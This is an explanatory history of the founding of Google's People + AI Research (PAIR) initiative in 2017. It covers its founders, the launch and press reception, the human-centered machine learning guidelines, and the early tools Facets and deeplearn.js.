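# The founding and launch of Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) initiative in 2017

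## Before July 2017: the visualization group and the designers who formed PAIR

Google announced People + AI Research (PAIR) on 10 July 2017 as a research initiative to study and redesign how people and AI systems interact. According to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, its founders were Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, both data visualization specialists, and Jess Holbrook, a user-experience researcher.

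The AI in question was machine learning. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote down. As Viégas explained to Reeve in *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, that works badly for a task like recognizing a face, because nobody can state the rules they use. Machine learning instead fits a model to examples. Viégas described a Japanese farmer's son who watched his mother sort cucumbers by hand for eight hours a day at harvest and built an image-recognition system to sort them by size. Engineers fit a model to one set of examples, the training data, and measure how well it does on a separate set, the test data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. When the examples are rows in a table, each column is a feature, meaning one recorded property of every example, such as a person's age.

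User experience (UX) is the study and design of how people use a product. UX researchers interview people, watch them try prototypes and report what they learn to the designers and engineers.

Google Brain was Google's research team for deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. (Google merged it into Google DeepMind in 2023.) Jeff Dean led the team. In 2016, he appeared with John Giannandrea, then head of search and machine intelligence, on *Machine learning*, a panel at Google's developer conference. Brain published research and built tools that other people used, notably TensorFlow, a software library for making neural networks.

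### The Big Picture group

Viégas studied graphic design and art history at the University of Kansas, wrote no code until the end of her last undergraduate year, and then earned a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab. Wattenberg had trained as a mathematician. They met at IBM and built Many Eyes there, which the biography *Fernanda Viégas* describes as an experiment in open, public data visualization. In 2010 they started their own studio in Viégas's living room. When Google called, they thought they had their first big client, but Google wanted to hire them.

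At Google they led a visualization group called Big Picture, which at first worked for many teams. The projects listed on Google's *Big Picture Group* page were open to the public and include a map of trending YouTube videos, a timeline of musical genres and a live map of denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

The group turned to machine learning gradually. Wattenberg co-authored a 2013 paper on predicting which advertisements people will click. On *Machine Learning*, his page about this work, he describes an application for monitoring a large, mission-critical model, which showed how a change in the model altered its output. A visualizer for TensorFlow followed in 2015 and drew the computations inside a model as an interactive diagram. Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues later explained its design in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep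 Learning Models in TensorFlow* (2017). Viégas told Reeve, in an interview that seems to date from 2018, that she and Wattenberg had joined Google Brain about two and a half years before, so around the turn of 2016. She still valued charts because they let people see a trend or an outlier at once, with no training in statistics.

TensorFlow Playground, released in 2016, is a web page where anyone can train a small neural network without writing code. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the last unit's output is close to the training data. In the Playground's classification problems, each example is a colored dot on a square, and the network learns to predict the dot's color from two features, x₁ and x₂, that give its position. When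 the user presses play, the lines between units thicken or change color as the weights change. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes one new feature, a small heatmap inside every unit that shows how the unit responds to each point on the square. The heatmaps show the first layer dividing the square with straight edges and later layers combining those divisions into curves.

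The user can also change nearly everything else, including the number of layers, the noise in the data, the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the inputs. For example, when one color fills a disk in the middle and the other color surrounds it, no straight line separates them, so a network with no middle layers fails if its only inputs are x₁ and x₂. It succeeds if the user adds x₁² and x₂², because the edge of the disk, x₁² + x₂² = r², is a straight line when one plots the squares. Setting the learning rate to its maximum can make training fail, and the user can see this happen. Smilkov and colleagues report that onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed to classify a spiral, and that Reddit users competed to solve it, but they did not test what anybody had learned, so it is harder to say whether the tool teaches people anything.

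The Embedding Projector, released the same year, was for people working with a real model. An embedding represents each piece of data as a point in space, ideally with related items near each other. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) give the example of an engineer with a song recommender who wants to find "Whole Lotta Love" close to "Stairway to Heaven", and "Let It Go" somewhere else. These spaces are hard to visualize because they often have hundreds of dimensions. In *Data visualization and designing AI*, Wattenberg and Viegas (2021) showed their audience that even a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit becomes a point in 784 dimensions when each pixel's brightness is a coordinate.

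The Projector brings such a space down to two or three dimensions in one of three ways:

- Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points spread out most and projects onto those. It suits a view of the overall shape.
- t-SNE, a nonlinear method, tends to keep close neighbors together and gives up on preserving the larger distances.
- In the custom view the user types two search terms. The program averages the points that match each term, and the difference between the two averages becomes an axis.

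The last of these was for hunting meaningful directions. Earlier researchers had found that subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman" gives something like a "female" direction, and Smilkov and colleagues knew of no other tool that helped people look for more. (There are newer tools of the general kind by now. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) reports rendering tests with millions of points.)

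Wattenberg has called the Projector a kind of scientific instrument, and his example is Google's translation network. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Johnson, Schuster and colleagues trained a single network on several language pairs, with a marker at the start of each sentence to name the target language. The network could then translate between pairs it had never seen together. To find out whether it stored sentences by language or by meaning, the team took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and had the network translate each version into the other two languages. This produced 444 translations, including some between Japanese and Korean, a pair the network had not been trained on. They recorded the network's internal state at each of the 9,978 steps and loaded the results into the Projector. The points clustered by meaning; for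 example, all the versions of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere lay together, whichever language they started from.

A second network, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, gave a messier picture. Many of its Portuguese-to-Spanish translations sat in a large region of their own, where quality tended to be lower. Those farther from their counterparts in a trained pair tended to score worse, but the correlation was only −0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The abstract reports hints of a universal "interlingua", which seems right, but the paper's conclusion that these models learn one is stronger than a few t-SNE plots can support. Wattenberg and Viegas themselves warn that nonlinear projections are weird and sometimes cause problems.

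### Holbrook, Lovejoy and human-centered machine learning

Holbrook has a doctorate in psychology. He worked on Windows at Microsoft, then on Amazon's website, then on Google's cloud platform, where ambitious people wanted to work around 2013. In User Interviews' *UX Lessons from a Decade Researching AI with Jess Holbrook of Microsoft*, he recalls Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google research director, saying in a presentation that the deep-learning revolution had begun. Holbrook joined his team in about 2014, when it consisted of Agüera y Arcas and ten engineers. Colleagues found the move odd because the team had no UX staff. It had no UX meetings either, so Holbrook went to the research scientists' meetings and read AI papers with them.

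He and Josh Lovejoy, a UX designer, began to draw general advice from the products around them and called it human-centered machine learning (HCML). One product was Google Clips, a camera that automatically chooses when to take a picture. In Google Design's *The UX of AI*, Lovejoy recounts that the team could not say what a good picture was, so he hired a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine-arts photographer to help define one. This led to a standard HCML exercise in which teams describe how a human expert would do the task today. Lovejoy's theory was that if a person can't do a task, an AI can't either. That is plainly false by 2026 as a general claim about AI, but it was a sensible guide for a camera that had to imitate a photographer's taste. The team also found that it had been too ambitious. Before it could teach the models about beauty, it had to teach them what to ignore,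 such as a finger over the lens or the inside of a pocket.

Lovejoy and Holbrook published their advice in 2017 as a seven-step article, which survives in IoT For All's reprint, *Human-Centered Design for Machine Learning*.

1. Find the human need first, with interviews, surveys, customer-support tickets and the other usual methods. Machine learning will not find the problem for you.
2. Ask whether machine learning solves it in a way nothing else can. Gmail reminds people of forgotten attachments by looking for words like "attached". A learned model would probably catch more cases, at far greater cost. Teams place their ideas on a grid, with user impact on one axis and dependence on machine learning on the other, and start with whatever scores high on both.
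3. Test before the model exists. Participants can bring their own photos or contacts, and researchers can show them right and wrong results. Or a colleague can secretly play the part of the AI, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz study.
4. Weigh the two kinds of mistake. A filter that takes a person for a troll and one that takes a troll for a person have each made one error, but the insulted person will mind more.
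5. Expect users and system to change each other. People form theories about how a system works, often wrong ones, and act on them, and their behavior then feeds back into the model. So research has to continue after launch, and giving feedback has to be easy.
6. Get the labels right. Write down what you assume users will prefer, try it on a crude prototype, and hire people who know the subject to choose the examples before paying for labels in bulk.
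7. Treat the engineers as creative partners. Show them stories and clips from user research, and don't dictate the solution.

Step four involves precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the true cases that it finds. If an album holds 100 playground photos, and a search returns 120 pictures of which 90 show playgrounds, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. Lovejoy and Holbrook favor recall here because a few stray pictures bother the user less than a missing one. For the troll filter, one would favor precision.

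The steps come from experience with Google's teams, and the article supports them with examples but no measurements. They mostly cover the case of one customer using one product. GroupLens' *Towards practices for human centered machine learning*, a later academic paper, likewise starts with the question of whether machine learning is appropriate, but it recommends that designers consider more than a single "user" and acknowledge that decisions in machine learning are political.

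Holbrook made the case more sharply in a talk at a PAIR conference on 26 September 2017. The wording here is not his, because the record, Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Jess Holbrook*, is a listener's hurried paraphrase. He argued that developers typically find a dataset and then look for a problem it might solve, when they should pick the problem first and then get the data. He said they discover bias after it has done harm, as when the news organization ProPublica exposed it in software that predicts reoffending, but could inspect the data beforehand. He also said they judge models by narrow tests, and he wanted them to ask how a model changes people's lives.

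The other contrasts concerned who controls the technology. Keyboards already adapted to their users, but Holbrook wanted users to adapt their own models, as a colleague had done by training a detector on photos of his pet raccoon. He proposed replacing a central store of data with federated learning, which keeps the data on people's devices and shares only what the models learn from it. He wanted experts from other fields to join the small group of machine-learning specialists. He also wanted people to keep teaching a model after its first round of training, when developers treated it as finished, for instance by drawing something and letting the network propose variations.

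His example of starting from the problem was diagnosing plant disease, for which one would collect tagged photographs of plants. The liveblog records only that much, but the seven steps suggest how the project might continue. Researchers would first visit farmers to learn how they spot disease now and whether a printed chart would work just as well. If it wouldn't, farmers could send photos to what they believed was an app, while a plant pathologist typed the replies. The farmers' reactions would help researchers decide how to balance missed infections against false alarms. If a missed infection could spread through a field while a false alarm took only an afternoon to check, recall would matter more than precision. The pathologist would then label the training photos, and someone would check them for gaps, such as a crop variety that appears only in healthy pictures. The project would succeed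 only if farmers lost less of their crop, even if the model scored well on the test data.

### What each side lacked

In a podcast, Holbrook spends one sentence on how the two efforts joined, describing Wattenberg and Viégas as exceptional scientists who worked across AI, visualization and the study of how people use computers. The reasons for joining have to be inferred from what each side wrote about its own work. The designers came close to admitting a need for the kind of tools Big Picture was building. In step seven, Lovejoy and Holbrook remark that the tools for visualizing a model in training "aren't great yet", so engineers often have to rely on imagination.

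There is less evidence in the other direction. The Projector's makers did ask people what they wanted, but those people were engineers and researchers inside Google who already worked with embeddings. The question of whether anyone outside needed the model at all belonged to HCML. Holbrook (2019), in *Identifying the intersections*, argues that UX staff make research scientists better at identifying the needs a model will meet. Viégas told Reeve that technologists build better systems if they start from the user, but she trained as a graphic designer and may well have believed that before she met Holbrook. At the launch, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, referred readers to a post on HCML for more on design.

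## 10 July 2017: the announcement, the three audiences and the first staff

Wattenberg and Viégas announced PAIR in a short post on Google's blog. They began with recent gains in speech recognition, image search and translation, then argued that AI could go further, and be more useful to everyone, if its builders thought about people from the start. PAIR would study what they called the "human side" of AI: how users relate to the technology, what new applications it makes possible, and how to include as many people as possible. It would publish research and release open-source tools.

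The website that accompanied Wattenberg and Viégas's post stated the thesis more technically: "we can go beyond optimizing objective functions." An objective function is the number that a model is trained to raise or lower, such as the count of wrong answers on the training data. In an interview with Google about three years later, Viégas gave an example of what such numbers can fail to measure. An app recommends ten well-rated cafes near you, so it does well by the usual measure. But all ten might be chains, and the small local shops might never appear.

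Wattenberg and Viégas offered the thesis as a belief and gave no evidence for it. Their opening examples give it little support, since speech recognition and translation had become more useful largely by becoming more accurate. The belief is still plausible, because an accurate model isn't useful if it solves a problem that nobody has. Dixon and Terry (2023), who led PAIR by then, quoted the thesis in *Responsible AI at Google Research* when they described PAIR's work, and they also called it a belief.

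Wattenberg and Viégas also propose in the post that designers treat AI as a material. A designer who knows what a model can do and how it fails, as a potter knows clay, might think of products that would not occur to the engineers who trained it. They cite computer graphics as a precedent, since it gave people better pictures but also led to new kinds of interfaces and applications. Wattenberg made the same comparison in an interview with the journalist Katharine Schwab, reprinted by Brandknew as *Google’s Next Design Project?*. He told her that somebody had to invent scroll bars and menus, and that nobody yet knew what the scroll bar of AI would be.

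The comparison only goes so far, because a scroll bar does the same thing every time and a learned model may not. Viégas made a related point in the same interview. The rules of an ordinary program stay put, she said, while machine-learning systems can go on changing, and designers had to work out how to design for that. (In 2017 this was truer of a recommender that engineers retrained on fresh clicks than of a face detector that they left alone for a year. But even a model that never changes can fail on an input nobody tried.)

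Wattenberg's example of a bad system was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Schwab mistakenly describes it as machine learning, though its author wrote its rules by hand. Wattenberg objected that ELIZA breaks sooner or later, so every conversation ends in disappointment. In 2026 the most familiar way to use AI is to type to it, which is much closer to using ELIZA than to using a scroll bar, so the problem seems to have been with ELIZA rather than with the idea of talking to a computer.

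### The three audiences

Wattenberg and Viégas divided PAIR's research by audience: engineers and researchers, domain experts (professionals in other fields who use AI at work), and everyday users.

For engineers and researchers, they asked how to make machine-learning systems easier to build and understand, and what teaching materials and practical tools this would take. This was the only group for which PAIR had software ready that day. It released Facets Overview and Facets Dive, two visualization tools for inspecting training data. Wattenberg and Viégas explained that machine-learning engineers have to "debug not just code, but data too." Even if the code that trains a face recognizer has no faults, the recognizer will do badly on people who hardly appear in its training photos. The Verge's *Google wants to make sure AI advances don’t leave anyone behind* (2017) includes a screenshot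 of Dive that groups faces by country of origin and shows errors next to correct identifications, so that an engineer can see where the data falls short. It makes sense that PAIR had tools for engineers first, since the Big Picture group had been making them for years.

In the post, Wattenberg and Viégas also promised educational materials, including guidelines for designing AI interfaces. Product designers, the natural readers of those guidelines, do not fit neatly into the three audiences. The post listed designers with doctors, technicians, farmers and musicians as professionals whom AI might assist, but designers also help to build AI products. For that work, the only resource they received at the launch was a link to the article on human-centered machine learning.

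PAIR had no product for domain experts, but it asked how AI could "aid and augment" their work. In his Fortune report, *This Is How Google Wants to ‘Humanize’ Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2017) pointed out that Wattenberg and Viégas had not explained how they would do this. 9to5Google suggested that a future system might tell a doctor why it had made a recommendation or prediction.

The Big Picture group did work on one possible part of such an explanation, a technique called SmoothGrad, which Google lists among the projects on the group's page. Researchers can calculate how strongly each pixel of an image affects a model's answer and display the result as a map, but these maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. In principle, a doctor could use the averaged map to see which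 part of a scan had led the model to its diagnosis. But SmoothGrad was a method for researchers, and somebody would still have had to build the software for doctors and test whether it improved their decisions.

The best example of what PAIR meant by helping a domain expert is Brendan Meade, a Harvard professor who studies earthquakes. Viégas told Schwab that Meade's work often required powerful computers to run for hours, for instance to predict aftershocks. He and Google were training neural networks to approximate some of those results in much less time and for less money. The usual method is to run the slow calculation on many inputs, then train a network on the pairs of inputs and results. The network can then estimate the result for a new input without repeating the calculation.

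Viégas hoped scientists would gain understanding from the networks as well as speed. The networks were fairly simple, and she wondered whether they were learning something about the physical world that scientists had so far needed "tons of math" to calculate. They might reveal a shortcut through known physics, which would be valuable. But a network that learns only from the output of a calculation has no information about the Earth beyond what went into the calculation. To find new physics, it would need to learn from measurements of real earthquakes.

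For everyday users, Wattenberg and Viégas asked how to make machine learning inclusive, whether design thinking (starting from people's needs and trying out ideas on them) could open up entirely new applications, and whether they could "democratize the technology". Democratization differs from inclusion. A phone that recognizes dark-skinned faces as reliably as light-skinned ones is more inclusive, but its owner has no more say in how it works. Democratizing the technology would require letting non-specialists build or train models themselves.

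*Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017), published that August, gives an example of the inclusion problem. Google's game Quick, Draw! asks players to draw an object and has a neural network guess what it is. Most of the more than 115,000 drawings of shoes showed something like a sneaker, and the network learned to recognize only that style as a shoe. So a player who drew a high heel would presumably have lost, even if the drawing was good.

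PAIR had no product for everyday users on launch day. 9to5Google expected them to benefit eventually from refinements to Google's apps that resulted from PAIR's work. A month later, PAIR took a step towards democratizing AI with deeplearn.js, a library for running neural networks in a web browser, but only programmers could use it.

### Who founded and led it

Wattenberg and Viégas signed the launch post, and reporters took them to be PAIR's leaders. Engadget reported in *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* that the two would lead the team, and Schwab wrote that they were running it. Neither the post nor the launch reports by Engadget, Fortune, The Verge and 9to5Google mention Holbrook.

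Google's later pages do name Holbrook. On 25 August 2017, Jana and Lovejoy credited Wattenberg, Viégas and Holbrook as the leaders of Facets. The speaker biography in Google Design's *Design Is [Smart]* describes Holbrook as co-leading PAIR. It is undated but calls his seven-step article with Lovejoy "recent", so it probably comes from 2017 or soon after. Lovejoy's biography on the same page doesn't mention PAIR. The speaker list for a London conference, Google's *Participatory Machine Learning* (2019), lists Wattenberg, Viégas and Holbrook as co-founders, and Google's profile of Viégas agrees.

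PAIR had three founders, but only Wattenberg and Viégas signed the post. There seems to be no public explanation for this, and it is less clear whether Holbrook was one of PAIR's leaders on the first day or became one in the following months. Perhaps only two people signed because the post came out of Google Brain. Wattenberg and Viégas both signed as Brain scientists, and 9to5Google described PAIR as part of the Brain team. Holbrook's biography places him in a group called Research and Machine Intelligence, and he was also UX lead there for AIY Projects, Google's do-it-yourself AI kits.

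### The first staff

PAIR started with 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget, The Verge and 9to5Google. No public list of the 12 seems to exist. No names appear in the surviving text from PAIR's 2017 website, and the old Big Picture site lists papers but not staff.

Credit lines identify some of the early members. Jana and Lovejoy wrote that James Wexler, Jimbo Wilson and Mahima Pushkarna "of PAIR" designed Facets. Wexler was a software engineer, and Pushkarna appears as a UX designer on the 2019 speaker list. Two more software engineers, Nikhil Thorat and Daniel Smilkov, who had both worked on the Embedding Projector, introduced deeplearn.js on 11 August. *Harness the Power of Machine Learning in Your Browser with Deeplearn.js* (Thorat and Smilkov, 2017) presented the library as part of PAIR's effort to open machine learning to as many people as possible.

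However, Thorat and Smilkov signed that post as members of the Google Big Picture Team. Wexler (2017) signed *Facets* the same way a week after the launch, but less than six weeks later Jana and Lovejoy placed him in PAIR. He most likely belonged to both groups, since Wattenberg and Viégas led both and Google later made Big Picture part of PAIR. If so, Google formed PAIR in July 2017 by giving an existing visualization group a larger mission and adding some UX people.

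The founders and the people named in these credit lines total eight. All eight may have been among the twelve, but it isn't certain that Google's figure included the founders or that Thorat and Smilkov worked on PAIR full time.

PAIR also had two visiting professors, Meade and the computer scientist Hal Abelson of MIT. Wattenberg and Viégas wrote that the pair were "focusing on education and science in the age of AI" without saying who did which. Meade evidently worked on science. The Big Picture group also worked with him on visualization, and Google's list of the group's papers includes one by Meade, Wilson, Viégas and others on displaying position measurements from navigation satellites, which geologists use to track ground movement. Abelson presumably worked on education, but the launch post doesn't describe a project of his.

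### Reception

The Verge covered PAIR mainly as an attempt to deal with bias. Its article cites face recognition that fails on dark-skinned users and language software that treats doctors as men and nurses as women, and it traces most such failures to incomplete or prejudiced data. This emphasis went further than the launch post, in which Wattenberg and Viégas wrote about inclusion but never used the word "bias". Still, it was a reasonable reading of the initiative as a whole, since the motto on PAIR's website promised partnerships between people and AI that would be "productive, enjoyable, and fair".

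Engadget also connected Facets with bias, but its example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, was a poor one. Tay became racist and sexist in 2016, and it picked up much of its abuse from Twitter users after its release, so an engineer using Facets to inspect the training data beforehand could not have seen those messages.

The Verge called twelve people "a bit of a small figure considering the scale of the problem". Google replied that PAIR was a company-wide initiative and would draw on expertise from other departments. 9to5Google likewise reported that it would work with several product groups. Google's reply is hard to evaluate because the company did not say how many people in those departments would take part or how much time they would give PAIR. Whether twelve was too few also depends on the task. Three people were enough to design Facets. But if the task was to make AI work equally well for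 everyone, at a company with tens of thousands of employees, twelve people could do little unless the product groups took their advice.

The Verge also reported that Google would set up grants and residencies to sponsor related research. Wattenberg and Viégas had not mentioned either, though they called research support an essential part of PAIR's mission. NDTV reported the same plan a day later, in a passage that survives in the Berkman Klein Center's *Google Announces PAIR, a Project Aimed at Improving AI and Machine Learning* (2017). NDTV's wording is so close to The Verge's that it probably isn't independent confirmation. Neither report gives a funding amount, a number of places or a starting date.

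Engadget likened PAIR's mission to that of the Partnership on AI, which Google had helped to launch the year before with Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Google called the two complementary. That seems reasonable, because the Partnership was a collaboration between companies, while PAIR was a research team within Google, with its own engineers and software to release. Engadget and The Verge also saw an overlap with OpenAI, and The Verge added the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, a project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

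Vanian was more interested in what Google stood to gain. He wrote that companies like Google already used AI to improve their existing products and now had to find entirely new ones. Alongside the promise that everyone would benefit from AI, he reported a complaint from some academics, who suspected that the big companies were hoarding talent and keeping breakthroughs to themselves for profit. PAIR's free tools and its work with two professors partly answered that complaint. But Schwab noted in the Brandknew article that Google could profit from that work too, because it would have a large potential market in universities if PAIR learned to build tools that scientists like Meade wanted to use.

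## July and August 2017: Facets, deeplearn.js and the PAIR-code account

PAIR began with Facets because of the need to debug data, which Wattenberg and Viégas had stressed at the launch. They thought training data was often a source of "opacity and confusion". A bug in data can be harder to find than a bug in code because it may be in just one row out of a million. Wexler pointed out that a dataset can hold hundreds of millions of examples with hundreds or even thousands of features each, far too much to read through. Bad data often causes no error message, so training finishes as usual and the model does somewhat worse than it should.

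Facets has two parts. Overview summarizes each feature across the whole dataset, and Dive displays the individual examples.

### Facets Overview

Wexler demonstrated both on *Adult* (1996), a well-known dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database, with 14 features such as age, education and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset has 32,561 records for training and 16,281 for testing.

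Overview first computes summary statistics for each feature. According to PyPI's *facets-overview*, the documentation for its Python code, it computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of a numeric feature, and the number of distinct values, most common value and average length of a text feature. Overview then charts each feature. It shows numbers as a histogram with ten bars of equal width, and text as one column per value, or as a cumulative curve if there are more than 20 values.

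Suspicious figures appear in bold red. In the census data, some numeric features turned red because so many of their values were zero. These zeros aren't necessarily mistakes, since one of the features is capital gains, and most people presumably had none that year. The highlighting helps engineers find possible problems, but they still have to know something about the subject to judge whether the data is wrong.

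An engineer can also load the training and test data together and compare their charts. The census training set is twice the size of the test set, so its bars would be about twice as tall even if both sets had the same mix of people. To correct for this, Overview can show percentages instead of counts.

When a dataset has hundreds of features, Overview can help users choose which charts to look at first. It can sort the charts by the amount of missing or zero values, or by either of two mathematical measures.

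The first is non-uniformity, which Overview measures with entropy. The standard definition is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bar i. Ten equally full bars give the maximum of about 3.32 bits. If 95% of the values fall in one bar and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, H is 0.44, and if all of them fall in one bar, it is 0. The least uniform features come first. PAIR's *Features Overview* recommends this ranking for finding surprising outliers. For example, one person with a recorded age of 9,999 would stretch the histogram so far that everybody else ended up in the first bar.

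The second ranking, distribution distance, starts with the features that differ most between the two datasets. The documentation on PyPI mentions a chi-square test but gives no formula. A common version for comparing two histograms is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / (pᵢ + qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the training and test data that fall in bin i. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 2 when no bin contains data from both datasets.

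Wexler's example of a large distance was the label. The training data record income as "<=50K" or ">50K", but the test data add a period to each label, so a computer treats them as four different values. About 76% of people in the dataset earned $50,000 or less, so the shares of the four values are roughly 0.76, 0.24, 0 and 0 in the training data and 0, 0, 0.76 and 0.24 in the test data. The formula gives 2, the highest possible distance, for a feature that should hardly have differed between the two.

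A perfect model that learned from the training labels would score 0 out of 16,281 if an engineer checked for exact matches with the test labels, because the test labels end with a period ("<=50K." instead of "<=50K").

A score of zero would make the engineer suspicious, but the error is harder to notice if the program first turns labels into numbers, with 1 for exactly ">50K" and 0 for anything else. Every test label then becomes 0. The perfect model scores about 76%, which looks merely mediocre, and a model that predicts a low income for everybody scores 100%. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.adult* makes this conversion, but only after stripping the period. So programmers still have to work around the problem that Wexler pointed out in 2017.

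Anyone who thought to compare the labels in the two files could have found the period without Facets. Overview helps because the engineer doesn't need to suspect a problem beforehand.

### Facets Dive

Dive draws each example as a separate item. The user picks one feature to divide the items into columns, another to divide them into rows and a third to color them, and the items move into place. Wexler's animation starts with all 16,281 people in the census test set. The user colors them by relationship (husband, wife, own child and so on), splits them by age and then splits them again by marital status. The user can also zoom in to see individual records.

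Commercial programs could already do much of this. *The What-If Tool* (2019), a paper on a later PAIR program that includes Dive, compares it to Tableau and Microsoft's Pivot. Unlike them, Dive keeps all the data in the memory of the user's own computer, so a hospital, for example, could inspect patient records without sending them to a server. This limits Dive to tens of thousands of examples, a tiny fraction of the datasets Wexler had described.

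If the examples are pictures, Dive can display the pictures themselves. Wexler and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They put the true labels in rows and a model's predictions in columns, which produces a ten-by-ten grid called a confusion matrix. Photos the model classified correctly lie on the diagonal. The cell where the cat row meets the frog column should contain cats the model mistook for frogs.

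One photo in that cell was labeled a cat but showed a frog, which the model had correctly identified. An ordinary confusion matrix shows only a count in each cell, so it would have included this photo among the model's errors.

The method worked here because the model's prediction differed from the label. If the model had also classified the frog as a cat, the photo would have been on the diagonal among many real cats, where few people would look for it.

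*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported a more systematic search, in which an algorithm flagged 275 suspicious labels among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Human checkers confirmed 54 of them as errors, or 0.54% of the test set. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figure was 5.85%.

These figures are probably too low, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm passed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that human reviewers of 40,000 labels in another dataset found 11.8% to be wrong or doubtful. The same kind of algorithm estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model it used, and at its default settings flagged less than a quarter of the labels the reviewers had identified. A person who looks at every picture in Dive might catch more errors, but few people will look through 40,000 pictures.

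### What Facets cannot show

Neither tool can show people who are not in the data. The census dataset's creators filtered out everyone aged 16 or under and everyone with no weekly working hours, so Overview has no empty bar for people without work and marks nothing in red. An engineer could find every chart satisfactory and still build a model that fails when a bank uses it on unemployed applicants. The engineer could discover this gap only by reading how the creators chose the records or by comparing the dataset with the population it is supposed to represent.

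The same goes for facts that nobody recorded. The census dataset has columns for race and sex but none for disability, so if a model did badly on disabled people, no arrangement or coloring of the items in Dive would reveal it. The sex column has only two values, so Dive also can't single out people who fit neither.

A group defined by several features can be hard to find even when the data records all of them. In *Dataopsy* (2023), which tested a newer visualization tool, one participant remarked that comparable tools such as Facets often allow only one or two dimensions at a time. A model may do well on women, older people and immigrants overall but badly on older immigrant women. To find them in Dive, the user would need to use the rows, columns and colors for sex, age and immigration status, leaving only a filter to mark the errors.

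### deeplearn.js

People could inspect their own data on the Facets demonstration website without installing anything. On 11 August 2017, Thorat and Smilkov released deeplearn.js 0.1.0, which let people train neural networks with no installation either. InfoQ's *Tensorflow with Javascript Brings Deep Learning to the Browser* traces the library to the success of TensorFlow Playground.

The main obstacle was speed, because web pages run on JavaScript, which is slow at heavy arithmetic. Neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which can do many small calculations at once, but browsers don't give web pages direct access to it for security reasons. Browsers instead offer WebGL, a standard that lets a page draw 3D graphics on the GPU. Earlier JavaScript libraries had either run slowly without the GPU or used it only to run models that were already trained. deeplearn.js used WebGL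 both to train models and to run them.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2019), in *TensorFlow.js*, explain how a program can do arithmetic by drawing a picture:

1. It stores the input numbers as images, with one number in the red channel of each pixel.
2. It asks WebGL to draw a square that has one pixel for every number in the answer.
3. For each pixel, the GPU runs a small program called a fragment shader. In a game the shader would work out the pixel's color. Here it looks up some of the input numbers and computes one number of the answer.
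4. The program reads the finished pixels back as numbers.

Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the computation in a neural network. The shader computes the pixel in row i and column j from row i of the first matrix and column j of the second. If these are (1, 2) and (3, 4), it computes 1×3 + 2×4 and sets the pixel's red value to 11. No pixel depends on another, so the GPU can compute them in parallel.

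Smilkov and colleagues measured how much WebGL sped up TensorFlow.js, the successor to deeplearn.js. They ran MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, on a single picture and averaged 100 runs. On a 2014 MacBook Pro it took 3,426 milliseconds in plain JavaScript and 49 with WebGL, about 70 times faster. At 49 milliseconds per frame, a program can process about 20 webcam frames a second, but at more than three seconds per frame it can't follow a moving hand. Version 0.1.0 of deeplearn.js may have been slower than TensorFlow.js. The timings cover only the use of a trained model, not training.

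The first version of deeplearn.js could run a calculation immediately or later. If a program contained the formula y = ax² + bx + c, immediate execution computed y as soon as the program reached that line, and the programmer could print the result. With delayed execution, the line only added the formula to a plan, called a graph, which the computer ran later.

deeplearn.js used immediate execution for running trained models and delayed execution for training. Training has to calculate how much each weight contributes to the error, and a library that has the whole plan in advance can prepare this calculation efficiently. But delayed execution is harder to debug, because the programmer can't simply print a value halfway through, and it needs special commands in place of ordinary loops and conditions. The developers soon gave it up. TensorFlow's *Releases* show that version 0.5.0 introduced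 immediate execution for training and 0.6.0 deleted the delayed kind. They thought immediate execution suited the way web developers were used to finding mistakes. This seems the right choice for a library meant to bring in newcomers, even at some cost in speed.

Thorat and Smilkov wanted to open machine learning to people who lacked powerful computers or experience with the usual software. deeplearn.js ran in the browser, which helped with both. A beginner in 2017 normally had to install Python, a machine-learning library and perhaps GPU drivers before training anything, and a teacher had to set all this up on every student's computer. With deeplearn.js, they could open a web page instead. Its demos let people train a network to recognize handwritten digits without writing code. The team behind ml5, a later library for artists and students, also identified installation as the first barrier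 for beginners and built on TensorFlow.js to avoid it.

At first, limited browser support kept deeplearn.js from reaching "as many people as possible". The early README (the file that introduces a project's code), which survives in a copy of PAIR's *deeplearnjs*, includes instructions to view the demos in Chrome on a desktop computer because they did not yet support phones, Firefox or Safari. Version 0.3.0 added support for iPhones. By 2019, Smilkov and colleagues reported that the library's successor could run on 99% of desktop devices and 98% of iPhones and iPads, but only 52% of Android devices. They attributed the gap to older Android devices without a GPU, so the people left out were probably often those who couldn't afford a newer phone.

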